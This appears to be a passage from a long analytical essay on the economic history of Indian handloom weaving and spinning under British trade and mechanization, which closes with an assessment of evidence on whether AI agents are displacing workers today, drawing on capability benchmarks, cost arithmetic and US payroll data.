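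Nagar replies that Madras had at least 200,000 looms, so 3,000 hardly matters, and that the Vizagapatam counts are unreliable, since they jump from 7,287 looms in 1860 to 34,004 in 1870. But Rajahmundry had about 12,000 looms in 1820, so its loss may have been as much as a fifth. If the early counts were that unreliable, they are also weak evidence for Nagar's own claim that Madras did not decline. Nagar multiplies the counts before 1870 by 1.44 to allow for missing looms. A correction that large could easily hide a moderate fall, and loom counts don't measure how many days a year each loom was used.

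Handlooms in the Punjab used 31 million pounds of cotton yarn in 1861 and 65 million in 1940, with most of the growth before 1883. Only 5 per cent of Punjabi looms had fly shuttles by 1942, compared with 81 per cent in Madras, partly because the province still used a lot of hand-spun yarn, which often broke under the faster shuttle. According to one table in the 1942 report, the Punjab alone used 35 million pounds of hand-spun yarn, more than Roy's figure of 30 million for all of India. Hand spinning may therefore have survived on a larger scale than the national figures suggest.

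In the Central Provinces, the number of Koshtis, a weaving caste, rose from 102,735 in 1872 to 129,559 in 1881, and the census commissioner concluded that weavers were not in decline. J. B. Fuller, an official who had studied weaving elsewhere, pointed out that the census counted Koshtis as weavers even if they had given up the loom. District officers were also reporting distress, and weavers were leaving for neighbouring Berar. Yet the historian Sumit Guha's estimates, which Nagar cites, suggest that employment in hand weaving held up until the twentieth century, so weavers may have become worse off without leaving the trade.

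The famines of the 1890s hit some weaving castes hard. Between 1891 and 1901 the population of the Central Provinces fell by 8.3 per cent, while the Pankas and Koris, two of the poorer weaving castes, declined by 15 and 20 per cent. The Koshtis declined by only 3.7 per cent.

### Railways, migrating weavers and the boycott of 1905

If caste is a bad measure of who was weaving, comparing caste with occupation might show who had stopped. For 210 districts in 1901, Hai subtracts the number of working handloom weavers from the population of the weaving castes and calls the difference "missing weavers". Hai then tests whether districts that the railways had brought closer to the ports had more missing weavers. Railway builders may have favoured places that were already different, so Hai generates 1,000 alternative railway networks and controls for how much closer to the ports each place would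 have come on average across them.

In districts where improved access was one standard deviation higher, the share of missing weavers was 1.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent of the population. When Hai separated the two parts of the measure, well-connected districts had more people from weaving castes but no fewer working weavers, so the higher share does not show that imports destroyed jobs along the railway lines. These districts also had more land under crops. Hai's explanation is that families who had already lost their trade moved to districts where farming was expanding.

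The measure is flawed, as Hai acknowledges, because it compares working weavers with whole castes, including children and other dependants. Weaving castes were 3.6 per cent of the average district's population and working weavers 1.1 per cent, so a little over two dependants per worker would explain the entire gap. Differences between districts may still mean something, but Hai has no caste figures from before the railways, so the migration is an inference. A comparison between districts also can't detect a loss that affected all of them equally.

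Hai's main interest is politics. The Swadeshi movement of 1905 urged Indians to boycott British cloth, and Hai used newspaper reports to locate 242 of its meetings and other events. Of nearly 1,500 towns, 11 per cent held at least one. The same difference in railway access raised a town's chance of holding one by 5 to 6 percentage points. Railway access did not predict which towns had joined the revolt of 1857, so towns with better access were probably not simply more rebellious to begin with.

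Hai also reports that skilled artisans in better-connected regions had higher wages and less unemployment. Hai suggests that former artisans there met educated townspeople who could organise them, but can't show that displaced weavers attended the meetings. If the argument is right, people stay angry about losing their work even after they find other jobs.

### The women who spun at home

The figure of 3.7 million spinning jobs lost after 1860 understates how many women lost work. Nagar counts full-time jobs, but most spinners worked part-time, so each job may represent two or more women.

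There is little direct evidence of what women did after they stopped spinning. Nagar finds that the price of yarn had to fall a long way before they stopped, which suggests that they had few alternatives. Some kept spinning for very little pay because their families' customs allowed them no other paid work.

The effect of cheap yarn on a spinner's household depended on whether it included a weaver. In Nimar, many spinners belonged to weavers' families, so cheap yarn ended the women's spinning but also cut the household's costs. A spinner with no weaver at home lost her income without that saving. Women in weaving families still had plenty of work, most of it unpaid. A 1908 report on the Central Provinces noted that Koshti men often took several wives to save on hired labour for starching yarn and preparing the loom.

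Nagar argues that it makes no sense to call the end of hand spinning deindustrialization, because the work paid so badly and India was then building a modern spinning industry. The point is fair for output, since Indian mills made more than three times as much yarn in 1900 as hand spinners had in 1860. But the mills employed 133,000 workers, about one for every 28 spinning jobs lost.

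## What would have happened under different policies

Most of India's textile job losses came after 1860, when machine-made goods were cheap and plentiful. We can't tell from the timing whether a different government could have saved those jobs. To answer that, Nagar uses the model in the 2024 thesis to estimate how many people would have spun and woven if India's ports had been closed, once with modern textile machinery and once without.

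### How the model works

The model has five sectors. One grows cotton and another spins it. Two weave, one making plain cloth that power looms can also produce and the other making patterned cloth that they can't. The last stands for the rest of the economy, mainly food. In each sector,

output = A × (workers)^γ

where A measures productivity and γ is again a number below one, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Nagar sets γ at 0.6 in farming, 0.75 in handloom weaving, 0.9 in hand spinning and 0.95 in factories.

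Households spend a roughly constant share of their income on cloth. Nagar assumes that they also buy handloom and mill cloth in fixed proportions whatever the prices, at about 38 square yards of handloom cloth for every 100 of mill cloth, because the market share of handlooms was steady after 1880. This assumption matters a great deal because it means that cheap mill cloth takes the market for plain cloth but can never draw buyers away from patterned cloth.

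Nagar fits the model to prices, wages and output at twenty-year intervals from 1820 to 1940, then uses it to simulate two versions of India with closed ports. In the first, mills start up in 1880 and are as productive as real Indian mills were. In the second, all spinners and weavers continue to work by hand, with almost unchanged methods. Nagar calls the second scenario "Gandhian", after Mahatma Gandhi, who urged Indians to spin and weave their own cloth.

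### Weaving jobs in 1880

The figures below are millions of weaving jobs, including mill jobs. The figures for actual history before 1880 are slightly lower than the direct count given earlier, because the model splits handloom cloth into two kinds.

| | Actual history | Closed, with machines | Closed, without machines | Trade's share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.52 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 100% |
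| 1840 | 2.37 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 100% |
| 1860 | 2.36 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 100% |
| 1880 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 3.30 | 10% |
| 1900 | 2.87 | 3.23 | 4.66 | 20% |
| 1920 | 2.52 | 2.89 | 5.24 | 14% |
| 1940 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 6.48 | 6% |

To see where the last column comes from, take 1880 with the unrounded numbers:

total shortfall = 3.297 − 1.691 = 1.606 million jobs

due to machines = 3.297 − 1.846 = 1.451 million

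due to trade = 1.846 − 1.691 = 0.155 million

Trade's share is 0.155 ÷ 1.606, or about 10 per cent.

The shortfall compares India with a hypothetical country where the population keeps growing and each weaver's output hardly changes, so the number of weavers has to grow too. Most of the 4.2 million jobs counted as lost by 1940 therefore never existed. Some of the others disappeared because handloom weavers adopted the fly shuttle, which Nagar counts as technology along with the mills.

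Spinning gives a similar result. As long as India has machines, the number of spinners collapses after 1860 whether the ports are open or closed. The model even suggests, misleadingly, that closing the ports would have reduced spinning jobs in 1880, because Nagar assumes that only mills spin from that year if India has machines and closes its ports. Hand spinners actually made 107 million of the country's 188 million pounds of yarn in 1880.

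Without machines, India would have had far more textile workers and much less cloth. Nagar concludes that technology was the ultimate cause of the job losses.

### What the 10 per cent rests on

In the model, trade accounts for the whole shortfall before 1880, because Nagar assumes that a closed India would have had no machines until then. The earlier figures are still relevant to policy, since with its ports closed India would have had about 700,000 more weaving jobs in 1860. If mills had then arrived in 1880, the ban on trade would only have postponed the loss, but by twenty or thirty years, which is most of a weaver's working life.

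British cloth did not cause all of these 700,000 job losses. In the model, trade had already eliminated 283,000 Indian weaving jobs by 1820, when India still exported more cloth than it imported. The most likely reason is that India also exported raw cotton, which made cotton more expensive for Indian weavers. Nagar thinks these exports probably hurt handloom weavers more than any other part of trade. A tariff on British cloth would not have restricted raw cotton exports.

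The 10 per cent also depends on the order of the two changes. Nagar adds machines to a closed India and then opens the ports. Nagar doesn't run the reverse case, in which the ports open before India has any mills, but the real India of 1880 was close to it, since Indian mills wove only 124 million square yards of cloth and net imports were 1,332 million. Without the Indian mills, British ones could have replaced their output, and the number of weavers would have been about the same. In this order, trade explains nearly all of the shortfall and Indian machinery almost none.

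Both calculations are correct. Weavers of plain cloth lost their work once machine-made cloth reached their customers, whether it came from Manchester or Bombay. There is still a good argument for putting technology first, because without machines somewhere there would have been no cheap cloth to import. But the claim that trade explains only a tenth of the shortfall implies that Indian mills would have done nearly all the same damage.

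### Would a closed India have built the mills?

In 1880 Indians used about 1,456 million square yards of factory cloth. To replace the imports, Indian mills would have had to weave nearly twelve times as much as they did. They wove only 551 million square yards in 1900 and did not reach 1,456 million until some time between then and 1920, so Nagar's scenario of an India closed to foreign trade requires a weaving industry at least twenty years ahead of the real one. India would also have had to build that industry without trade, although, as Nagar points out, it actually imported virtually all its textile machinery and at first brought many of its managers and skilled workers from the West.

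Nagar argues that these generous assumptions make trade look more harmful than it was. Productive mills make closed India richer, people spend some of the extra income on handloom cloth, and the gap between closed and open India grows. This is right if the only uncertainty is how productive the mills would have been. But if the mills had come late, handlooms would have gone on making plain cloth. As a rough guide, if mills in closed India had displaced only half as many weavers as Nagar assumes, there would have been 2.57 million weaving jobs in 1880, and trade would explain 55 per cent of the shortfall instead of 10 per cent.

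The assumption isn't absurd, since high cloth prices in a closed market would have been a strong reason to build mills. Bengal had a mill making yarn for local weavers as early as the 1830s. West Pakistan had hardly any cotton mills when it separated from India in 1947, and it built them quickly once it stopped getting cloth from Bombay. But West Pakistan could buy machinery abroad, unlike a country with no foreign trade.

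Closing the ports would also have hurt some textile workers. Indian mills spun 573 million pounds of yarn in 1900, of which net exports were 247 million pounds, and the mills would have lost those sales.

Closing the ports is also different from ending colonial rule. An independent Indian government would probably have taxed foreign cloth rather than banned all trade. Nagar also keeps farm productivity and the size of the workforce the same in all three versions, so the comparison leaves out any effect British rule had on either. And the model starts in 1820, long after the Company's agents had forced down weavers' pay at Khirpai.

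Closed ports would also not have kept machine-made cloth out of the poorer provinces. In 1939 Bombay Presidency, the large western province around the city, had 58 per cent of India's cotton mill workers, while Bihar had almost none. Nagar remarks that in the twentieth century such provinces had more reason to blame Bombay than Manchester.

### Did Parliament's bans produce the machines?

Nagar takes the British machines as given. If British laws helped create them, what Nagar counts as technology was partly the result of political power.

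O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt (1991), in *Political components of the industrial revolution*, argued that Parliament's protection gave the English cotton industry an important boost between the Calico Acts and their repeal in 1774. Griffiths, Hunt and O'Brien (2008), in *Scottish, Irish and imperial connexions*, traced the spinning machines to a wider set of political and national interests, including the changing trade between textile producers in England, Scotland and Ireland.

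Broadberry and Gupta think protection had a neutral effect. They argue that traders got round the Acts and that a ban at home did nothing to help British cloth in export markets. They also argue that shelter from Indian competition would, if anything, have delayed the inventions by making them less urgent.

Their own trade figures cast doubt on the first of these points. In 1722–24 Britain imported Indian cotton cloth worth £437,000 a year and re-exported £484,000. In 1772–74 it imported £697,000 and re-exported £701,000. Some cloth certainly stayed in Britain despite these figures, because the authorities prosecuted people for selling it, but nobody knows how much. Ten years after repeal, British customers were keeping £949,000 worth a year. If smugglers had already been supplying that much before 1774, the illegal trade would have been larger than the Company's total recorded imports. The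 two sets of figures use different prices, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the Acts kept a good deal of Indian cloth out of the British market.

Parthasarathi (2023), in *The Indian challenge and the rise of Manchester*, explains how the loss of Indian cloth could have led to machines. British printers had been printing on plain white cloth from India. After they lost it, they settled in the 1730s on a substitute with a cotton weft and a linen warp, because British cotton yarn was too weak to serve as warp. The colours came out uneven on this poor imitation because linen and cotton take dye differently.

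On this account, Lancashire's problem was the quality of its yarn, not a shortage of it. Richard Arkwright promoted the water-frame by promising cotton warps for cloth that would "bleach, print, wash and wear better". Samuel Crompton recalled that he started work on what became the mule because he was "grieved at the bad yarn I had to weave". Parthasarathi found nobody in eighteenth-century Britain who gave a yarn shortage as the reason for the inventions. That explanation became popular in the early nineteenth century, when Manchester's manufacturers supported free trade and had little reason to remember how much Parliament had helped them.

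The inventors' words are good evidence that they were trying to match Indian cloth, but weaker evidence that the bans mattered. Indian cloth would have set the standard without the bans, and Lancashire was also competing with it in West Africa, where the Acts gave no protection. The bans did give Lancashire customers in Britain who could no longer buy the better Indian cloth.

The growth of the industry also suggests that protection was not enough by itself. British use of raw cotton rose from about 1.5 million pounds a year in the 1720s to 3.5 million in the 1760s, which is slow growth for forty years behind a ban. In the 1780s, with the ban gone and the new machines at work, it was 15.5 million. (Manufacturers did not give up on protection at once. In the same decade, after the mule had made British muslin possible, they persuaded Parliament to put a high tariff on Indian muslins.)

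Broadberry and Gupta offer the United States as a warning about protection. American cotton mills grew up behind very high tariffs in the nineteenth century and never competed abroad for long. But protection didn't stop them from widely adopting ring spinning and the automatic loom, both of which saved labour. They failed abroad because American wages were too high for even these machines to offset.

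The Acts probably helped British machine spinning get started by giving an industry that could not yet match Indian cloth a market for its own. No one has estimated how much later the machines would have come without the Acts, and it is very hard to say because we cannot observe what Britain would have done without them.

### The French blockade

France offers a better test, because the Napoleonic Wars protected some parts of the country from foreign competition much more than others. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses this difference to study what happens to a new industry when imports become more expensive for a few years.

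In the middle of the eighteenth century the British and French cotton industries were about the same size. By 1790 Britain had an estimated 18,000 spinning jennies and France had 900. The French government sent spies to Britain, subsidised machine builders and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers, but French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much as British yarn when the blockade began. One reason was that Britain prohibited the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. Political power therefore helped to preserve Britain's technical lead, whether or not it had created that lead.

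In late 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the European continent. Smugglers soon brought them in anyway, mostly through southern Europe, where the British navy was strong and Spain was in revolt from 1808. British yarn that used to cross the Channel now reached northern France by long detours, while routes to the south changed much less.

In a 2015 draft, Juhász used a shipping newspaper, *Lloyd's List*, to find the routes in use before and during the wars, and calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district). Juhász counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 of a kilometre by land, since sea transport was much cheaper. By this measure, the average distance from London rose from 379 kilometres to 1,055.

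Juhász then compared the number of mechanical spindles in each department in 1803 and 1812. Departments where the distance had grown more added more spindles. The predicted gain for a department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance is larger than for one at the 25th percentile, by about as many spindles as the average department had at the end of the blockade.

The effect outlasted the war. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about 3 more in 1840 and 5 or 6 more in 1887. Departments that gained spindles this way also had higher industrial output per person, but only until the second half of the century. The 2015 draft also reports higher output per worker in their spinning firms thirty years later, though the abstract of the published article leaves this out.

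Something else about the north might have caused the growth, so Juhász ran placebo tests and checked whether wool spinning and leather tanning had followed the same pattern. The results support protection as the cause. But the method compares parts of France with each other, so it can't show how much protection added to French spinning as a whole, and some of the northern growth may have come at the expense of the south, where spinning later shrank. Britain and France also kept tariffs on each other's cotton goods after the war, so higher spinning capacity doesn't prove that French firms could have survived free trade. Juhász responds that French cotton exports grew substantially after 1815, even relative to Britain's.

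Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that such arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". India was not at the frontier in spinning in 1815, so the French result gives some support to the idea that a tariff could have brought mills to India earlier.

But the incentive to buy machines was weaker in India. Juhász cites an estimate that the first jennies cost about seven weeks of a British spinner's wages. If Indian spinners, like Indian weavers, earned a sixth of British wages, a jenny would have cost them about 42 weeks' wages, unless local carpenters could build it for less. A tariff makes hand spinning more profitable as well as machine spinning, so investors may see no need for machines where labour is cheap.

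The blockade encouraged French firms to install machines, which replace hand spinners, so the French case doesn't show that protection saves hand workers. If a tariff had done the same in India after 1815, the country would have had its own mills sooner, with Indian owners and workers, but its hand spinners would probably have lost their work sooner too.

### India's tariffs between the wars

India got tariff protection only after the British government let it set higher duties in the 1920s and 1930s. Nagar estimates that between 1920 and 1940 imports fell from 23 to 7 per cent of the Indian cloth market by value, while the share of Indian mills rose from 28 to 50 per cent. The handlooms' share also fell, from 49 to 43 per cent.

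Arthi, Lampe and colleagues (2021) find in *Deliberate Surrender?* that these tariffs reduced India's total imports but substantially increased its imports from Britain. Imports from Britain could rise because India charged lower duties on British goods than on those of rivals such as Japan. The policy is therefore a poor guide to what an independent India would have done, since a government free to choose would have had less reason to favour Lancashire.

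Handloom weaving kept losing workers despite the tariffs because the fly shuttle was still reducing the number needed. Even more weavers might have left without the tariffs, since cheap imports could have taken more of their customers. Nagar's model can't be used to test this because its assumption of fixed proportions rules it out.

Nagar thinks the mills did little with their advantage. Nagar sees little sign in Bombay that new firms learned from one another and so improved the whole industry, a benefit economists often cite to defend protection. Few people there tried to invent or build machinery, and the mill owners' association put most of its energy into lobbying for tariffs. Until the 1930s Indian mills refused to run two or three shifts a day, although their East Asian competitors did. Nagar also thinks the industry didn't need protection to grow.

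India gained little from tariffs in the 1930s, but this does not show that it would have gained little in the 1830s. Bombay had been spinning by machine for more than sixty years when it got protection, whereas French spinners, who seem to have had the opposite experience, got theirs when machine spinning was new to them.

### Countries with more or less control of their tariffs

Countries outside the British empire give some idea of what earlier protection might have done. Mexico became independent in 1821 and set its own high tariffs. In the 1870s, by Williamson's figures, imports supplied 40 per cent of its cloth market, a smaller share than in India. The Ottoman Empire was never a colony, but a treaty it signed with Britain in 1838 kept its import duties low. It made nearly all its own cloth in the 1820s, but by the 1870s imports supplied well over half.

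Control of tariffs therefore seems to have mattered more than formal independence. The comparison is small, though, and Mexico differed from India and the Ottoman Empire in many other ways. The figures also measure market shares, not jobs, and a Mexican hand weaver could still lose customers to a Mexican mill protected by the tariff.

China comes closest to the case that Nagar's model leaves out, a country open to foreign yarn with almost no mills of its own. It kept its own government, but treaties with foreign powers held down its tariffs. Its rulers also blocked spinning machinery for a time, fearing it would weaken their hold on power. This did not protect hand spinners, because China could not also keep out machine-made yarn. Indian mills exported 160 to 200 million pounds of yarn a year in the 1890s, more than all of India's hand spinners had made before the mills came, and China was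 an important market.

Japan's experience suggests that tariffs were not essential. Treaties denied Japan full control of its tariffs until 1911, and its cotton mills started decades after India's, but they had overtaken India's by the interwar years. Nagar attributes this mainly to Japanese mills cutting the number of workers per machine, which Indian mills didn't do. A tariff on Lancashire's cloth would not have changed how Indian mills were staffed.

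## The case that AI displaces workers because it does the work better or more cheaply

Lancashire's mills could undersell Indian weavers because machines raised output per worker by more than enough to offset Britain's higher wages. The equivalent claim about AI is that it can do some tasks as well as people for less money, even after the buyer pays to check the results and redo the failures. People who think this is already displacing workers can point to two trends. AI systems complete far longer and harder tasks than they did two years ago. And since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI (those where it could do a large share of the tasks) has fallen, while the number in other occupations has grown.

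### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI's progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR paid skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed them. It then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are AI models that can use software tools and work through many steps on their own. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs for the task. The agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

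In March 2025 the best AI models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this measure with longer tasks in November 2026. The latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Most of the human times for the updated tasks are estimates, though. The agents usually finish several times faster than people.

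The exact figure is uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that AI has about as much trouble with tasks that take people 2 minutes as with those that take 30. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR found that other reasonable curves could lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. A 35 per cent cut would still leave about 26 hours of a 40-hour week, so the improvement since 2025 is much larger than this source of error.

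METR gives several reasons why a long horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace workers. The people it timed were new to each project, much like new hires, and experienced staff would have been faster. The tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that are hard to score.

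OpenAI's own records suggest that this makes a big difference. *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published in November, gives data on how its staff use agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Success on nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks would put the agents' 50 per cent horizon on this work at about three hours at most, less than a tenth of METR's figure. The comparison is rough, because the agents and the tasks were different.

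Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80 per cent success rate, which is closer to what an employer would want. The horizons projected from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Some of the tasks staff give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But vague and badly planned tasks are a normal part of a job, so an employer should give the internal figures more weight than METR's.

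METR has also started to test this kind of work. Faisal reports that it asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of them good enough. The best model came close to the standard, though, and a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

### Tests closer to ordinary jobs

OpenAI's GDPval covers many more occupations than METR's tasks. Professionals in each field compare an AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites GDPval's 2025 result that the best systems matched or beat the human experts up to 47 per cent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then. But GDPval gives the AI a clear brief and the files it needs, so it leaves out finding out what a client wants and revising the result when the client is unhappy.

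Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who make a rival test, object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval's fields were chosen by their share of the economy, even though AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their objection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but studying jobs in general requires a broad range of occupations.

The Remote Labor Index, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, used 240 real freelance projects in fields such as video, architecture and game development. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's, and the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The result is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to current models. But it came out within weeks of GDPval's 47 per cent, so the choice of tasks and pass mark can change the apparent threat to jobs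 from negligible to enormous. The index is also biased, since it left out easier freelance work such as short pieces of writing.

More recently, the research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65 per cent on average. Hong then tried newer models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

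Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample. A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that the models finished 65 per cent of the tasks. A chart that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be useless until someone fixes it, although fixing it may take less time than starting again. Mollick (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

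### When a cheap attempt is worth making

An AI that often fails can still be cheaper than a person. Suppose a person does a task for $50, while an AI attempt costs $4 and checking it costs $10. If the AI succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the person redoes the failures at the usual price, the average cost is $34 per task.

expected cost = attempt + check + (chance of failure × person's price)

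= $4 + $10 + (0.4 × $50) = $34

The employer saves $16 a task. The table gives the expected cost at other success rates and prices, with checking still at $10.

| Success rate | Attempt costs $1 | Attempt costs $4 | Attempt costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $51.00 | $54.00 | $70.00 |
| 40% | $41.00 | $44.00 | $60.00 |
| 60% | $31.00 | $34.00 | $50.00 |
| 80% | $21.00 | $24.00 | $40.00 |
| 95% | $13.50 | $16.50 | $32.50 |

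At $4 an attempt, the AI is worth using if it succeeds more than 28 per cent of the time, because the $14 spent on every task is 28 per cent of $50. At $20 an attempt, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Once attempts are cheap, raising the success rate saves more than cutting the price further. Raising it from 60 to 80 per cent saves $10 a task, while cutting the price from $4 to $1 saves $3.

Checking matters more than the price of the attempt. If the checker had to repeat much of the work and charged $30, the expected cost would be $54, and the person would be cheaper. Checkers also miss some failures. If they charge the original price but catch only nine failures in ten, and each missed failure costs the employer $200, the expected cost rises to $40. If each missed failure costs $1,000, it is $72. So AI can be cheaper than a person for drafting product descriptions but too expensive for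 drafting contracts, even with the same success rate at both.

When an AI agent fails a task, a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on that last group, which makes its overall success rate 50 per cent. A task it has just failed is probably one it can never do, so a second attempt has only a one-in-six chance of success. That attempt would cost $14 and save about $8 on average. If failures were due only to chance, a second attempt would succeed half the time and save $25 on average.

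Attempts are not always cheap either. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. That is far more than the cost of employing even a researcher paid a million dollars a year, whose salary comes to about $4,000 per working day. But the researchers may be running experiments that nobody would otherwise have done, so the agents may not be replacing anyone. Kan and colleagues think the most expensive model already costs more than it is worth for many tasks.

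In the example with a cost of $34, if people do the checking, the employer still spends $30 a task on human labour, 40 per cent less than before. If the employer passes on the whole saving and customers respond by buying two-thirds more, people will have as much paid work as they had at the start. If customers buy the same amount as before, two-fifths of the work will be gone. An AI can therefore be technically superior without reducing employment. It counts as technically superior only if its price covers the seller's costs, which some AI companies' prices may not.

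The best experimental evidence is about AI that helps workers. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent, which cuts labour cost per call by about 13 per cent if wages don't change. New and less skilled workers resolved 30 per cent more issues an hour, while the most skilled got no faster and the quality of their answers fell slightly. In another experiment, programmers using an AI coding tool finished tasks 56 per cent faster, but a separate study across several firms found gains of 10 to 30 per cent. These are gains in speed on particular tasks, and firms may respond by using fewer workers or by doing more work.

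### The young workers in the payroll data

The strongest evidence that AI is already displacing people comes from the payroll records of ADP. The company handles pay for one in six American workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen revised their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2026 with data up to June, and they find no sign of widespread job losses. But their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed ones. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap. SIEPR names young software developers and customer service representatives as notable examples of the decline.

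Since November 2022, employment of this age group has fallen by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the others. The 19 per cent is the gap between the two (89/110 ≈ 0.81), not the fall in employment, and only about half of it comes from jobs that disappeared.

Some of the growth in less exposed occupations may also come from people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers and ten move from the exposed group to the other. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18 per cent, although everyone still has a job. The real groups differ in size, and nobody knows how many people have switched, so the gap is better evidence that young people are losing access to certain occupations than that they are out of work.

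Several findings fit the idea that AI is doing the work. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it as an assistant. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI models learn well. Employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Most of the decline among young workers came from employers hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay hardly changed.

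There are other explanations for the fall in hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and two papers that SIEPR cites find that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between the two events. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may have made junior staff less valuable, since they learn more slowly away from their colleagues.

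Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these points. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR reports that when they added further controls in a February 2026 update, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. This weakens the evidence that AI displaced workers in the first year after ChatGPT, but it makes AI a more believable cause of the later decline, because the models of 2022 could not have replaced many people.

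Other results weaken the case. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In the November 2025 version of their paper, they compared workers within the same firms and found a relative decline of 16 per cent. This was the best reply to the over-hiring explanation, because a firm that had over-hired would presumably cut back in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. In the 2026 version, such estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on the details of the method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI probably caused some of it, particularly since 2024, but the data don't show how much.

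### Studies that find little effect

Broader measures show much less displacement. SIEPR finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. These figures are a weak test of the payroll finding, however, because they classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer.

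Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid this problem by looking at graduates directly. They use the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026 to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group, or spike compared with earlier summers. Including people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, which supports one of the rival explanations.

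Their result is compatible with the 19 per cent gap if young people shut out of exposed occupations have found other jobs. That would still be displacement, and it may harm these workers if the new jobs pay less or waste their training.

In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet. Some of the recent change had started before ChatGPT. SIEPR cites the study as evidence that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was fairly stable. A measure of the whole workforce would easily miss losses confined to people in their early twenties.

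Denmark has better data on who uses AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay. Most researchers who study exposure have to guess from an occupation's tasks whether its workers use AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard could compare workers and workplaces that used it with those that didn't. They found that AI had changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. The study is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about agents that can do a day's programming.

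A study of American firms that bought AI services found that their employment grew by 10 per cent over the next two years. Most of that growth came from the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. But firms that expect to grow have more money and more reason to buy new tools, so the result doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

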